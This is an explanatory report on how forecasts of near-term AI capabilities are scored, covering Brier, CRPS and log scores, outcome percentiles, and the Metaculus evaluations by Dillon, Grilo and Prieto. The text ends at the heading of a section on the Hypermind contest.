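# How accurate forecasts of near-term AI capabilities have been

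## How is a forecast about AI scored, and what counts as leaning one way?

Forecasts of near-term AI capabilities are numerical predictions of what AI systems will do by a stated date, usually months or a few years ahead. They cover things anyone can later look up, such as the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), the computing power of the fastest machines or the revenue of an AI company. Since about 2019, several organisations have collected large numbers of these forecasts from volunteers, experts and entrants in prize tournaments. Many of the dates have now passed, so we can check how accurate the forecasts were and whether they tended to be too slow, meaning forecasters expected less progress than happened by the date, or too fast, meaning they expected more.

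A few organisations have done most of the checking. Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people forecast science, technology and geopolitics. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023) scored the answers in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Since 2025 it has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (described in *Introducing LEAP*), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments). Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a benchmarking hub that collects test results for leading AI models (*Epoch Impact Report 2025*). AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, publishes explainers and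 demonstrations of AI. It surveyed forecasters about 2025 with the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, which invited them back for another year in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### One question, from wording to resolution

One question in that survey was "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each problem, an AI system receives the code and a description of a fault and has to edit the code so that automatic tests pass. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

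The fullest rules for what counts as "best performance" appear in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold. Any AI system counted, with whatever tools its makers gave it, provided it had no unfair advantage over a human engineer and its computing cost no more than the engineer's wages. Scores inflated by training on the test problems were to be adjusted or excluded. Developers could not run a system several times and keep the attempt that passed the tests, since working engineers do not get to see the tests. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for its o3 model, which Binksmith and colleagues excluded under this rule because it was the best of five attempts.

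This is a continuous question because its answer is a number. The forecaster gives a probability distribution, or at least a middle value and a range around it. For a binary question, such as "Will the score exceed 85%?", the forecaster gives only the probability of yes. It is easy to turn one kind into the other. Manifold, for example, split the scale into six ranges that people could bet on separately, and in one snapshot of the market the traders gave 59% to the range from 75% to 85% and 31% to the range from 85% to 90%.

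Scorers rarely grade individual forecasters. They usually grade an aggregate, which combines many forecasts into one, most often by taking the median, the value with half the answers above it and half below. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median, called the Community Prediction, and a separate Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result further from the middle to offset systematic human biases. Aggregates usually score better than most of the people who contribute to them, so a good aggregate score is weak evidence that the typical contributor forecast well.

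The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and its resolution date. The survey's horizon was eleven to thirteen months. On the platform's own version, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), ten people made forecasts between 9 and 17 February 2025, a horizon of about ten and a half months. Their median was 94.2%, with half of the combined probability between 90.5% and 96.9%.

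A forecasting question resolves when its answer is officially settled under rules written in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that this question resolved at 80.9%. The survey's median forecast was 88%, about seven points too high, so it overestimated the pace of progress.

Some questions never get an answer to score forecasts against. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled. A question in the AI Digest survey about OpenAI's rating of its models' powers of persuasion had no answer because OpenAI stopped tracking that category. Answers can also change after they are settled. Epoch AI raised the final figure for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

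### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Statisticians insist that the rule be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die roll to show how easily a rule can fail this test. If the score is the probability given to whatever happened, someone who rightly thinks a six has a 17% chance averages 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

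The Brier score, for binary questions, is proper. It is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability of yes and o is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not; lower is better. Metaculus judges the scores against two reference points. Always saying 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens. Picking probabilities at random earns about 0.33 on average, because the average of (1 − p)² over all values of p between 0 and 1 is one third. Zero is out of reach on uncertain questions, since even a forecaster who knows that an event has exactly a 30% chance will average 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. That is one reason why Metaculus and a critic could disagree over whether a score of 0.207 was "near chance".

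The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to whole distributions:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a value of x or less, y is the true value, and 1{y ≤ x} is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes the CRPS as the Brier score for the question "will the value be at most x?", added up over every possible x. If a forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 70 and 90 on a test and the result is 85, her CRPS is about 2.9 points. From 70 to 85, F rises from 0 to 0.75, which contributes 20 × 0.75³ ÷ 3 ≈ 2.81 points. From 85 to 90, the gap between F and 1 shrinks from 0.25 to 0, which contributes 20 × 0.25³ ÷ 3 ≈ 0.10. Her CRPS would have been 1.7 if the result had been 80, the centre of her range, and 11.7 if it had been 95, outside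 the range.

The CRPS is in the same unit as the outcome, and *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) points out that it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Treated as a single number, the survey's 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified therefore scores 7.1 points. To average over questions in different units, Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1. A forecast spread evenly over that range scores about 0.167 on average if the truth is equally likely to fall anywhere, and it scored 0.172 on the AI questions that Metaculus examined. A score of 0.20 is better than chance as a Brier score but worse than chance as a rescaled CRPS.

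The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, ln p. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event occurs and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The score heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. In an example from Metaculus' guide, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. Higher is better on Metaculus, although many statisticians flip the sign so that lower is better. For continuous questions, the probability density at the true value replaces p. With the range rescaled to 0–1, an even spread scores ln 1 = 0, so any positive score beats it. A forecast that gives the true value twice the density of an even spread scores ln 2, about 0.69.

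The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores better. The log score is "local", meaning it depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred. In an example from an explainer titled *Scoring Rules*, two people forecast the goals in a soccer match and give the same probability to the actual result. Their log scores are equal, but one does worse on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) because they put a good deal of probability on far-off results. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticizes the CRPS for giving better scores to outcomes near the forecast's median, even when the forecaster put little probability there.

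A forecast's score also depends on when the forecast is taken. Prieto scored the forecasts as they stood when each question closed. Muehlbacher, who worked at Metaculus, objected that many of these questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the platform, and preferred an average over the whole time a question was open.

### Inaccuracy, poor calibration and lean

Forecasts can score badly for several reasons. The broadest is inaccuracy, meaning the forecasts were far from what happened. They may also be poorly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur. In a well-calibrated set, events given a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. Forecasts lean one way when their errors across many questions tend to fall on the same side.

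Good calibration does not require much knowledge. Imagine ten binary questions of which three resolve yes. One person says 30% every time and is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 60% for five of the questions, three of which come true, and 0% for the other five, none of which does. She is just as well calibrated and scores 0.12, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Bosse and colleagues separate these parts by sorting forecasts into bins of similar probability:

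Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

N is the number of forecasts, and nₖ is the number in bin k. In that bin, fₖ is the average forecast and oₖ is the share of questions that resolved yes. The share that resolved yes overall is ō. The first term measures miscalibration. The second, refinement, is subtracted and measures how well the forecasts separate questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. The last term depends only on the questions. In the example, the last term is 0.21 and miscalibration is zero for both people, and the better forecaster's refinement is 0.09.

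Leaning one way is one kind of miscalibration. Forecasters may also state ranges that are too narrow, so that outcomes fall outside them equally often on both sides, or too wide, so that outcomes rarely fall outside them. Researchers on expert judgment call leaning one way location bias and stating ranges that are too narrow overconfidence, and *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) lists the two as distinct topics.

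A forecaster can also lean one way and still forecast well. Bosse and colleagues had several language models forecast 1,499 questions on world affairs. Of the questions that settled, 29% resolved yes. The models' average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, so they all leaned toward yes, but their Brier scores of 0.134 to 0.179 were all well below 0.25.

### The outcome percentile

The outcome percentile is the standard tool for finding a lean in forecasts on continuous questions. It is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the true value, so an outcome at the forecast's median has a percentile of 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the result of 80.9% fell below the lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast. Its percentile was therefore under 0.25, which means the forecast was too fast. On a question about progress, a percentile near 1 means the forecast was too slow.

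That reading works only if a higher number means more progress. Some benchmarks use scores that fall as systems improve, such as error rate and perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. Prieto reverse-coded questions about these scores, which amounts to replacing a percentile u with 1 − u, so that a high value always meant the forecast was too slow.

If a forecaster's distributions are right, then over many questions a tenth of outcomes will fall in the lowest tenth of her distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. Statisticians call the percentile where an outcome falls the probability integral transform, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) describes how to check calibration with a histogram of these values. If outcomes cluster in the top percentiles, the forecasts underestimated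 progress. Clusters at both ends mean the ranges were too narrow, and a cluster in the middle means they were too wide.

To check whether percentiles might have clustered by chance, Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value between 0 and 1, the test compares the share of observed percentiles up to that value with the share expected if they were evenly spread, then takes the largest gap. If chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty, the gap counts as evidence that the spread is uneven.

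### A worked example

Eight invented questions show how these measures can give different results. Answers to all of them are on a scale from 0 to 100%. For each one, a forecaster named Ana spreads her probability evenly over a range 40 points wide. Questions 6 and 7 are about error rates, where lower is better. The last column gives the CRPS of a chance forecast, which spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 100%.

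| Question | Ana's range | Outcome | Raw percentile | After reverse-coding | Ana's CRPS | Chance CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding test | 50–90 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 2. Mathematics test | 20–60 | 56 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| 3. Computer-use test | 30–70 | 64 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| 4. Security test | 40–80 | 78 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| 5. Science test | 50–90 | 68 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.4 | 11.6 |
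| 6. Speech error rate | 10–50 | 22 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 4.9 | 16.2 |
| 7. Factual error rate | 20–60 | 28 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 6.9 | 13.2 |
| 8. Reading test | 40–80 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Average | | | 0.63 | 0.75 | 6.8 | 13.0 |

Ana's forecasts lean one way. After reverse-coding, seven of her eight percentiles are above 0.5, and their average is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.89. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is widest just below 0.60. An even spread would put 60% of the percentiles under that point, but only one of Ana's eight (12.5%) is there. The gap of 0.475 just exceeds the threshold for eight values, about 0.45. Without reverse-coding, the average would be 0.63, the confidence interval would include 0.5 and the largest gap would shrink to 0.25, so neither test would detect the lean.

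She also beats chance, scoring 6.8 against 13.0, and she would pass a common calibration check. The middle 80% of her range contains the outcome on seven of the eight questions (on question 2 the outcome is exactly on the edge), which is about as often as it should. A scorer who counts only how many outcomes fell inside people's ranges can therefore miss a lean.

Her log score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, on every question, because the outcome always falls within her range and she spreads her probability evenly across it. On question 2 she does better than the chance forecast on the log score but worse on the CRPS, because the outcome, 56, is close to the middle of the scale and near the top of her range.

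A second forecaster, Ben, states narrow ranges 20 points wide and misses every outcome by ten points beyond the edge. He is too slow on questions 1, 4, 6 and 7 and too fast on the rest. Half of his reverse-coded percentiles are therefore 1 and half are 0, and the average is exactly 0.5. Ben has no lean, but he has a CRPS of 16.7 on every question, worse than chance. He fails the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test too, with a gap of 0.5, because the test picks up unevenness of any sort. A failed test has to be read beside the average, or beside the histogram, before anyone calls it a lean. (How many real questions it takes to detect one is a harder matter than this tidy set suggests.)

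Opposite leans can also cancel out. If Ana had been too fast on four more questions about company revenue, pooling all twelve might have shown no lean. Prieto therefore tested each category of question separately as well as the whole set.

### Baselines

A forecast's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simpler method. The usual comparison is chance, which means giving 50% on a binary question or spreading probability evenly across the range on a continuous one. Chance is easy to beat, and on a continuous question its score depends on how wide a range the question's author chose. But counting how often a forecast beats chance can make a good forecast look worse than it is. In Muehlbacher's example, someone who knows the exact odds of every total of two dice still scores worse than an even spread whenever the total is 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 or 12, which happens on one throw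 in three. Beating chance on 70% of questions may therefore be close to the best anyone could do.

"No change" is the forecast that the latest value will persist. It is a strong baseline for slow-moving quantities, like the share of people who name technology as their country's main problem. For a question about the best score so far, it is nearly the lowest answer possible, because a record can't fall unless a score is disqualified, so a forecaster who always gave it would lean too slow. The forecast also depends on which value counts as the latest. For SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues record a rise from 55% to 62% during December 2024, while Epoch AI gives the starting point as 55%, or 71.7% for people who answered after the o3 announcement, although the rules had excluded that score. The final score was 80.9%, so "no change" would have missed by 26, 19 or 9 points from starting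 values of 55%, 62% and 71.7%, while the survey's median missed by 7.

Trend extrapolation, which assumes recent progress will continue at the same rate, is the hardest of the three to beat and to define. If the December 2024 pace of seven points a month had continued, the top score on SWE-bench Verified would have passed 100% by the end of June. Some weeks later, a trader commenting on *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* noted that the top score had gained only 2.4 points in three months, a pace that would have left it in the low or middle 70s at the end of the year. The actual result fell between these two extrapolations, so whether a forecaster beat the trend depends on which one the scorer uses.

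## How accurate have Metaculus forecasts about AI been, and which way did they err?

Metaculus began collecting AI forecasts in large numbers at the end of 2018, and its staff and several outsiders have scored them since. The published scores are hard to compare because each scorer chose different questions and used forecasts from a different point in a question's lifetime, and only some checked whether the forecasts erred in one direction as well as how accurate they were.

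### The early questions, 2018 to 2021

Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus ran a tournament with the AI Index, a Stanford University project that collects data about AI. The organisers used interviews to draw up 100 questions that they expected policymakers to find useful, and forecasters made about 2,700 predictions on them. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarizes a workshop where Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus presented an early result. The community's average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.146, well below the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast.

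This evidence is thin because many of the 100 questions were still open, and the published summary omits how many had resolved and when Metaculus took the forecasts. A Brier score also doesn't show the direction of error, so forecasts that scored 0.146 could have underestimated AI progress, overestimated it or done neither.

In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked whether Metaculus forecasts about AI erred in a consistent direction. He collected all 259 AI questions on the site, 64 of which had resolved and were usable. For each of these he took the community forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, reasoning that by the end the answer is often obvious and the forecast has gone to 1% or 99%. This makes his test harder on forecasters than one that uses closing forecasts.

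Dillon's clearest sign of bias came from 41 binary questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If those forecasts were right and the questions were independent, Dillon calculated, the probability of 11 or fewer was 2.5%. When he used the more cautious forecast at the 25th percentile of forecasters for each question, which implied about 13.7 developments, that probability rose to 25%. Dillon warned that both probabilities are too low because AI developments tend to happen together.

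Progress was faster than forecast on eight of the 16 numeric questions and slower on the other eight, so the errors did not lean either way. But forecasters were much too confident. Only two of the 16 outcomes fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would have about a 0.2% chance of getting two or fewer. The two outcomes that fell within that range were both counts of research papers, which Dillon thought easier to extrapolate than the rest.

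Of 41 questions of the form "When will X happen?", seven had resolved, and six of those seven events came earlier than forecast. This seems to contradict the results of the binary questions, but Dillon distrusted it because of a selection effect. A question that allows any date up to 2040 can only have resolved by 2021 if the event came early. Questions about events that come later would still be open, and so missing from the count.

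Dillon's remedy was to count every date question, open or resolved, and compare the number of events forecasters had expected by then with the number that had happened. Eleven events had a forecast chance of at least 25% of having happened already. Even using the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands, the forecasts implied nearly six events, but four had occurred. The sample is tiny, and Dillon noted that one more event perhaps should have counted.

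Later work supports his caution. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the events (1.7%) had a scheduled resolution date still in the future, but they visibly changed the calibration curve. The distortion could be much larger in a set of AI questions, where long-dated "when" questions are common.

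Dillon found weak evidence that the Metaculus community had expected more AI progress than occurred. Later summaries can be misread as meaning the opposite. Prieto, for instance, describes the result as weak evidence of "bias towards faster progress", which readers could take to mean that progress was faster than forecast.

Dillon's sample might have been larger if more overdue questions had been resolved. One question writer told Dillon that he intended to resolve up to 40 of his own overdue AI questions within weeks, but he had not done so eighteen months later.

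### The 2023 dispute over "near chance"

Grilo (March 2023), in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, reported Brier scores from Metaculus' public track-record page. Averaged over the whole time each question was open, the Community Prediction scored 0.126 on all resolved questions but 0.237 on those in the category "Artificial intelligence". He concluded that the community performed "close to random predictions" on AI, but noted that the Metaculus Prediction, the weighted aggregate, did much better at 0.168.

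In reply to a reader, Grilo also gave the scores at fixed times before resolution, for the same AI category:

| Time before resolution | Number of questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

Six months or more ahead, the community did about as well as someone who always says 50%. The Metaculus Prediction's better scores at longer horizons probably don't reflect greater skill. The number of questions shrinks from 46 to 13, and Grilo pointed out that long-lived questions tend to resolve yes less often, which makes a good score easier to get.

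Metaculus replied in May 2023 with an analysis of every resolved question in any of its AI categories. The analysis covered 64 binary questions with 10,497 forecasts and 88 continuous questions with 13,683. Metaculus weighted each forecast by how long it stood.

| | Binary questions (Brier) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
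| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The gap between 0.237 and 0.207 comes from the choice of questions. A follow-up that April, *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023), listed both sets and obtained almost the same figures as Metaculus, with 0.234 for the 46 questions in the "Artificial intelligence" category and 0.210 for all 64. The other 18 questions therefore averaged about 0.15. Neither analysis explains why forecasts on those 18 scored so much better.

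Metaculus also argued that a Brier score of 0.207 need not mean poor forecasting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of p can expect a score of p(1 − p), which equals 0.207 when p is about 29% or 71%. If most questions have true probabilities between those values, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect to score worse than 0.207. Metaculus then simulated random outcomes for its 64 questions many times, treating the community's forecasts as the true probabilities. Nearly a quarter of the runs scored worse than 0.207.

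The mathematics is right, and Dillon had found a similar result two years earlier. The community's forecasts on the 41 binary questions he analyzed had a Brier score of 0.2027, and perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same probabilities would have expected 0.2032. The score alone is therefore no reason to call the community miscalibrated.

But a forecaster who knows only the base rate, the share of questions that resolve yes, can be calibrated too. Grilo calculated that always predicting 36.5%, the base rate he used for AI questions, would score 0.232. The community's 0.207 is about 11% better than that, and the Metaculus Prediction's 0.182 is about 22% better. Across all Metaculus questions, 34% of which resolved yes, always predicting the base rate would score 0.224, and the community's 0.127 is 43% better. The community therefore improved on the base rate for AI questions, but by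 about a quarter as much as it did across all questions.

Luck could account for a good part of the community's improvement on the base rate. If each question had a 29% chance of resolving yes, the Brier score of a forecaster who always said 29% would have a standard error of about 0.024 over 64 questions, which is about the size of that improvement.

The comparison is a little unfair to the community, since nobody knew the base rate in advance. Grilo therefore built a forecaster that used only information available when each question opened. It applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of yes as (1 + earlier questions that resolved yes) ÷ (2 + all earlier questions that resolved), counting only questions in the same category. On 56 AI questions this rule scored 0.248, about the same as always forecasting 50%. The community did clearly better, scoring 0.210 on the slightly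 larger set. Even a tenth of the way through the time a question was open, the community scored 0.226 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182.

Metaculus had stronger evidence of accuracy on continuous questions. When it resampled the 88 questions at random to test the effect of luck, its forecasts did as badly as an even spread of probability across the range in fewer than one run in a thousand. The Metaculus Prediction scored slightly worse than the plain community median, 0.103 against 0.096. Muehlbacher, one of the three Metaculus staff who wrote the reply, explained that the community was already overconfident on its worst continuous AI questions, and the weighted aggregate makes forecasts more extreme. That fits Dillon's finding that only two of 16 numeric outcomes fell within the range that should have contained half of them.

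Metaculus staff have an interest in showing that the company's forecasts are good, as a commenter noted under the reply when asking for the data and code. Muehlbacher pointed to Metaculus' public data interface and offered to send the code, which he had not yet cleaned up for release. This interest is more of a concern for how Metaculus interpreted the scores than for the scores themselves. Grilo's independent score of 0.210 confirms the 0.207, and he gave the Metaculus Prediction a better score over 64 AI questions (0.160) than Metaculus gave itself (0.182). But the staff chose to compare the scores with 50% and random guessing rather than a base rate.

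These 152 questions also cover much more than AI capabilities, since Metaculus' AI categories include legislation, export bans, company strategy and the popularity of research fields. A score on such a mixture is weak evidence of whether people can forecast benchmark results. None of the 2023 figures so far shows which way the forecasts erred.

### Prieto's analysis of the AI Progress Tournament

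In an analysis published in July 2023, Prieto tested whether the forecasts erred in one direction, using a more suitable set of questions. The questions came from Open Philanthropy's tournament, which offered prize money. Of the tournament's 111 questions, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. All 69 had numeric answers, and most came due in June 2021, January 2022 or February 2023. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed, between four months and two years before the answer was known.

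Accuracy was modest. The mean log score was 0.701 and the median 0.868, where an even spread over the range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts beat zero. Forecasters did far worse on AI than on all continuous questions on Metaculus, where the average score was 2.17. The size of the gap depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the mean scores imply that forecasters gave the true value about twice the density of an even spread on AI questions and about nine times on all continuous questions. With base 2, which Metaculus staff have used to explain the score, the multiples are about 1.6 and 4.5. Prieto thought the AI questions might be harder or might have attracted less careful forecasting, despite the prizes. Muehlbacher objected that these questions closed unusually long before they resolved, and this is probably part of the explanation too.

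A few questions have a large effect on the mean score. Two about graphics chips, which measured performance per dollar, scored −8.07 and −5.67. Forecasters expected the figure to rise to about 63 by June 2021 and 69 by January 2022, but it fell to 41 and then 23 because chip prices rose sharply. Without those two questions, the mean would be 0.93. Four benchmark questions scored above 5 because the record barely moved, if at all, and the forecast had a narrow spike of probability at or close to the result. One of these, about the best score in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by February 2023, scored above 5 even though the spike held less than a quarter of the probability and the median forecast was more than 30 times the actual score. The mean for the other 28 benchmark questions is 0.04, which is no better than an even spread of probability.

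Prieto found no lean toward forecasts that were too fast or too slow when he pooled all 69 questions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not distinguish the outcome percentiles from an even spread. The result changed when he split the questions into four categories. The averages below come from the question-by-question data he published with the analysis. Percentiles above 0.5 mean the forecasts were too slow.

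| Category | Questions | Mean outcome percentile | 95% interval | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.54 | 1.21 |
| Compute | 10 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Publication counts | 17 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.32 | 1.00 |
| All | 69 | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.51 | 0.70 |

Forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated growth in economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but the interval for that estimate includes 0.5, which is consistent with no bias. These opposite errors cancel out when all the questions are pooled. All 15 questions whose outcomes fell outside the forecast's interquartile range on the side of faster progress were about benchmarks.

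Prieto's notes on individual questions suggest that the benchmark forecasts underestimated progress because many of them stayed close to the existing record. On COCO, a test in which systems locate objects in photographs, the middle half of the forecast for the best score in June 2021 ran from 57.3 to 57.6, and the result was 58.7. A paper that beat the record had appeared about a month after the question closed, and Prieto saw nothing unusual in the size of the jump. On One Billion Word, a test of how well a system predicts the next word, someone set a new record a few days before the question closed. The Metaculus Prediction put nearly all its weight close to that figure, as though no one would improve on it in the remaining nine months, while the ordinary community forecast was more spread out.

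Forecasts on benchmark questions clearly underestimated progress when made a few months ahead, but those made nearly two years ahead had no lean on average. Prieto's percentiles average 0.77 for the 11 benchmark questions due in June 2021, 0.65 for the ten due in January 2022 and 0.47 for the 11 due in February 2023. Some of the later questions asked about benchmarks whose records had stopped rising. The top score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94 on all three dates, while forecasters expected 91.85 by the last one. The record on WikiSQL, where systems translate questions into database queries, stayed at 87.80, while forecasters expected 91.60. Mishra and colleagues observed that researchers tend to abandon easier tests for harder ones, so a flat record on an old test may mean that few people were still trying to beat it.

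These 32 questions cover only 13 benchmarks, most of which appear two or three times, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated questions would. The interval for the benchmark average barely excludes 0.5.

When Metaculus forecasters expected faster growth than occurred, they had usually assumed that a recent trend would continue, and it slowed. They expected 9,582 new preprints on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, and 8,066 appeared. Prieto commented that "Metaculus bet on exponential growth continuing." For February 2023, their median forecast was that the largest AI training run would use about 57,000 petaFLOPS-days of computation (a petaFLOPS-day is a day's work for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second), but the actual figure was about 32,000. Their median forecast for Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was 75% too high, partly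 because technology shares slumped in 2022.

Prieto wrote that when forecasts overestimated progress, they did so by a lot, and that the outcome was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. His published data do not quite support this, since 14 outcomes fell below the 10th percentile and 24 fell between the 10th and the 50th. Still, 14 is twice as many as would be expected below the 10th percentile if the forecasts were well calibrated.

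Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the time between closing and resolution grew, and controlling for the category of question made no difference. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a severe loss of accuracy over time. He fitted a straight line to log score against time in days, and the 95% interval for its slope ran from −0.002 to 0.002. A slope of −0.002 a day would lower the log score by 0.73 over a year, more than the average score. Accuracy also had no relation to the number of forecasters, although most of these questions had between 25 and 100, and Prieto suspected that adding more people in that range makes little difference.

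Prieto gave several reasons to doubt that the category results show AI advancing quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The questions about supercomputers used the TOP500 list, a ranking of machines that mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Chip prices rose because of two temporary factors, supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prieto added that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

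Prieto told Muehlbacher he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. He would not bet on this continuing, because forecasters might learn from it and he thought they already had to some extent. Metaculus then opened a question on how much its community would continue to underestimate benchmark progress.

Prieto compared the tournament with an earlier series that Metaculus ran on a separate part of its site in late 2019 and early 2020. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered those questions. Of the 34 that had resolved, 23 were binary and 11 were continuous. This group did much better than the tournament's forecasters, with a mean log score of 1.766 on continuous questions against 0.701. On binary questions they scored 0.246, also better than chance.

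Prieto found no lean in the earlier series, but he considered its 34 questions too few to split by category, which is how the tournament's leans had shown up. He found very weak evidence that the binary forecasts were underconfident, meaning too close to 50%. He estimated a factor that would be 1 if the forecasts were calibrated and lower if they were underconfident. The estimate was 0.48, but the interval ran from 0.15 to 1.00. It is hard to tell whether the better score came from better forecasters or easier questions.

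### Since 2023

There appears to be no later scoring of Metaculus' AI questions as systematic as Prieto's, and so no published estimate of how accurate its forecasts were on AI questions resolved from 2024 to 2026, or which way they erred. The available results are scattered. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts for the mathematics benchmark MATH and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had because it expected a little more progress.

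Metaculus and others have scored many forecasts since then, but mostly to compare how well AI systems and people forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* draws together ten analyses by Metaculus and about 80 outside sources on the subject. These comparisons use questions on many topics, and the analysts don't score forecasts about AI separately.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three language models with the Metaculus community on 568 resolved binary questions and gives the community a Brier score of 0.084. This does not show that the community's AI forecasts have improved since 2023, when its score on AI questions was 0.207, because the 568 questions are not limited to AI and the community was already scoring far better on general questions than on AI ones. Brier scores also depend on when forecasts are scored. In 2023, Grilo found that the community's score on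 all questions was 0.126 when averaged over the time each question was open and 0.092 at resolution.

In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still recommended frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with systematic tracking of each forecaster's accuracy. It argued that nobody can test forecasts of artificial general intelligence directly before it arrives, so forecasters have to earn trust on questions that resolve sooner.

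Metaculus has plenty of questions for testing whether its AI forecasts lean one way. A July 2026 list of its open questions included one on the best score before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. That question had 755 forecasters, several times as many as any question in Prieto's set, and a median forecast of 96.5%. Metaculus' track-record page lets anyone filter resolved questions by category and choose the point in a question's lifetime at which to score its forecasts. Anyone testing for a lean would also have to reverse-code some of the questions and sort them all by subject, as Prieto did.

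## What did the forecasting tournaments begun in 2021 and 2022 get wrong about AI?

Progress on benchmarks was slightly faster than in the Metaculus forecasts that Prieto scored. Two other projects from the same period had much larger errors. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest in August 2021, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT in 2022. Most participants in both underestimated how quickly language models would improve at mathematics and general knowledge.

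### The Hypermind contest and its first results

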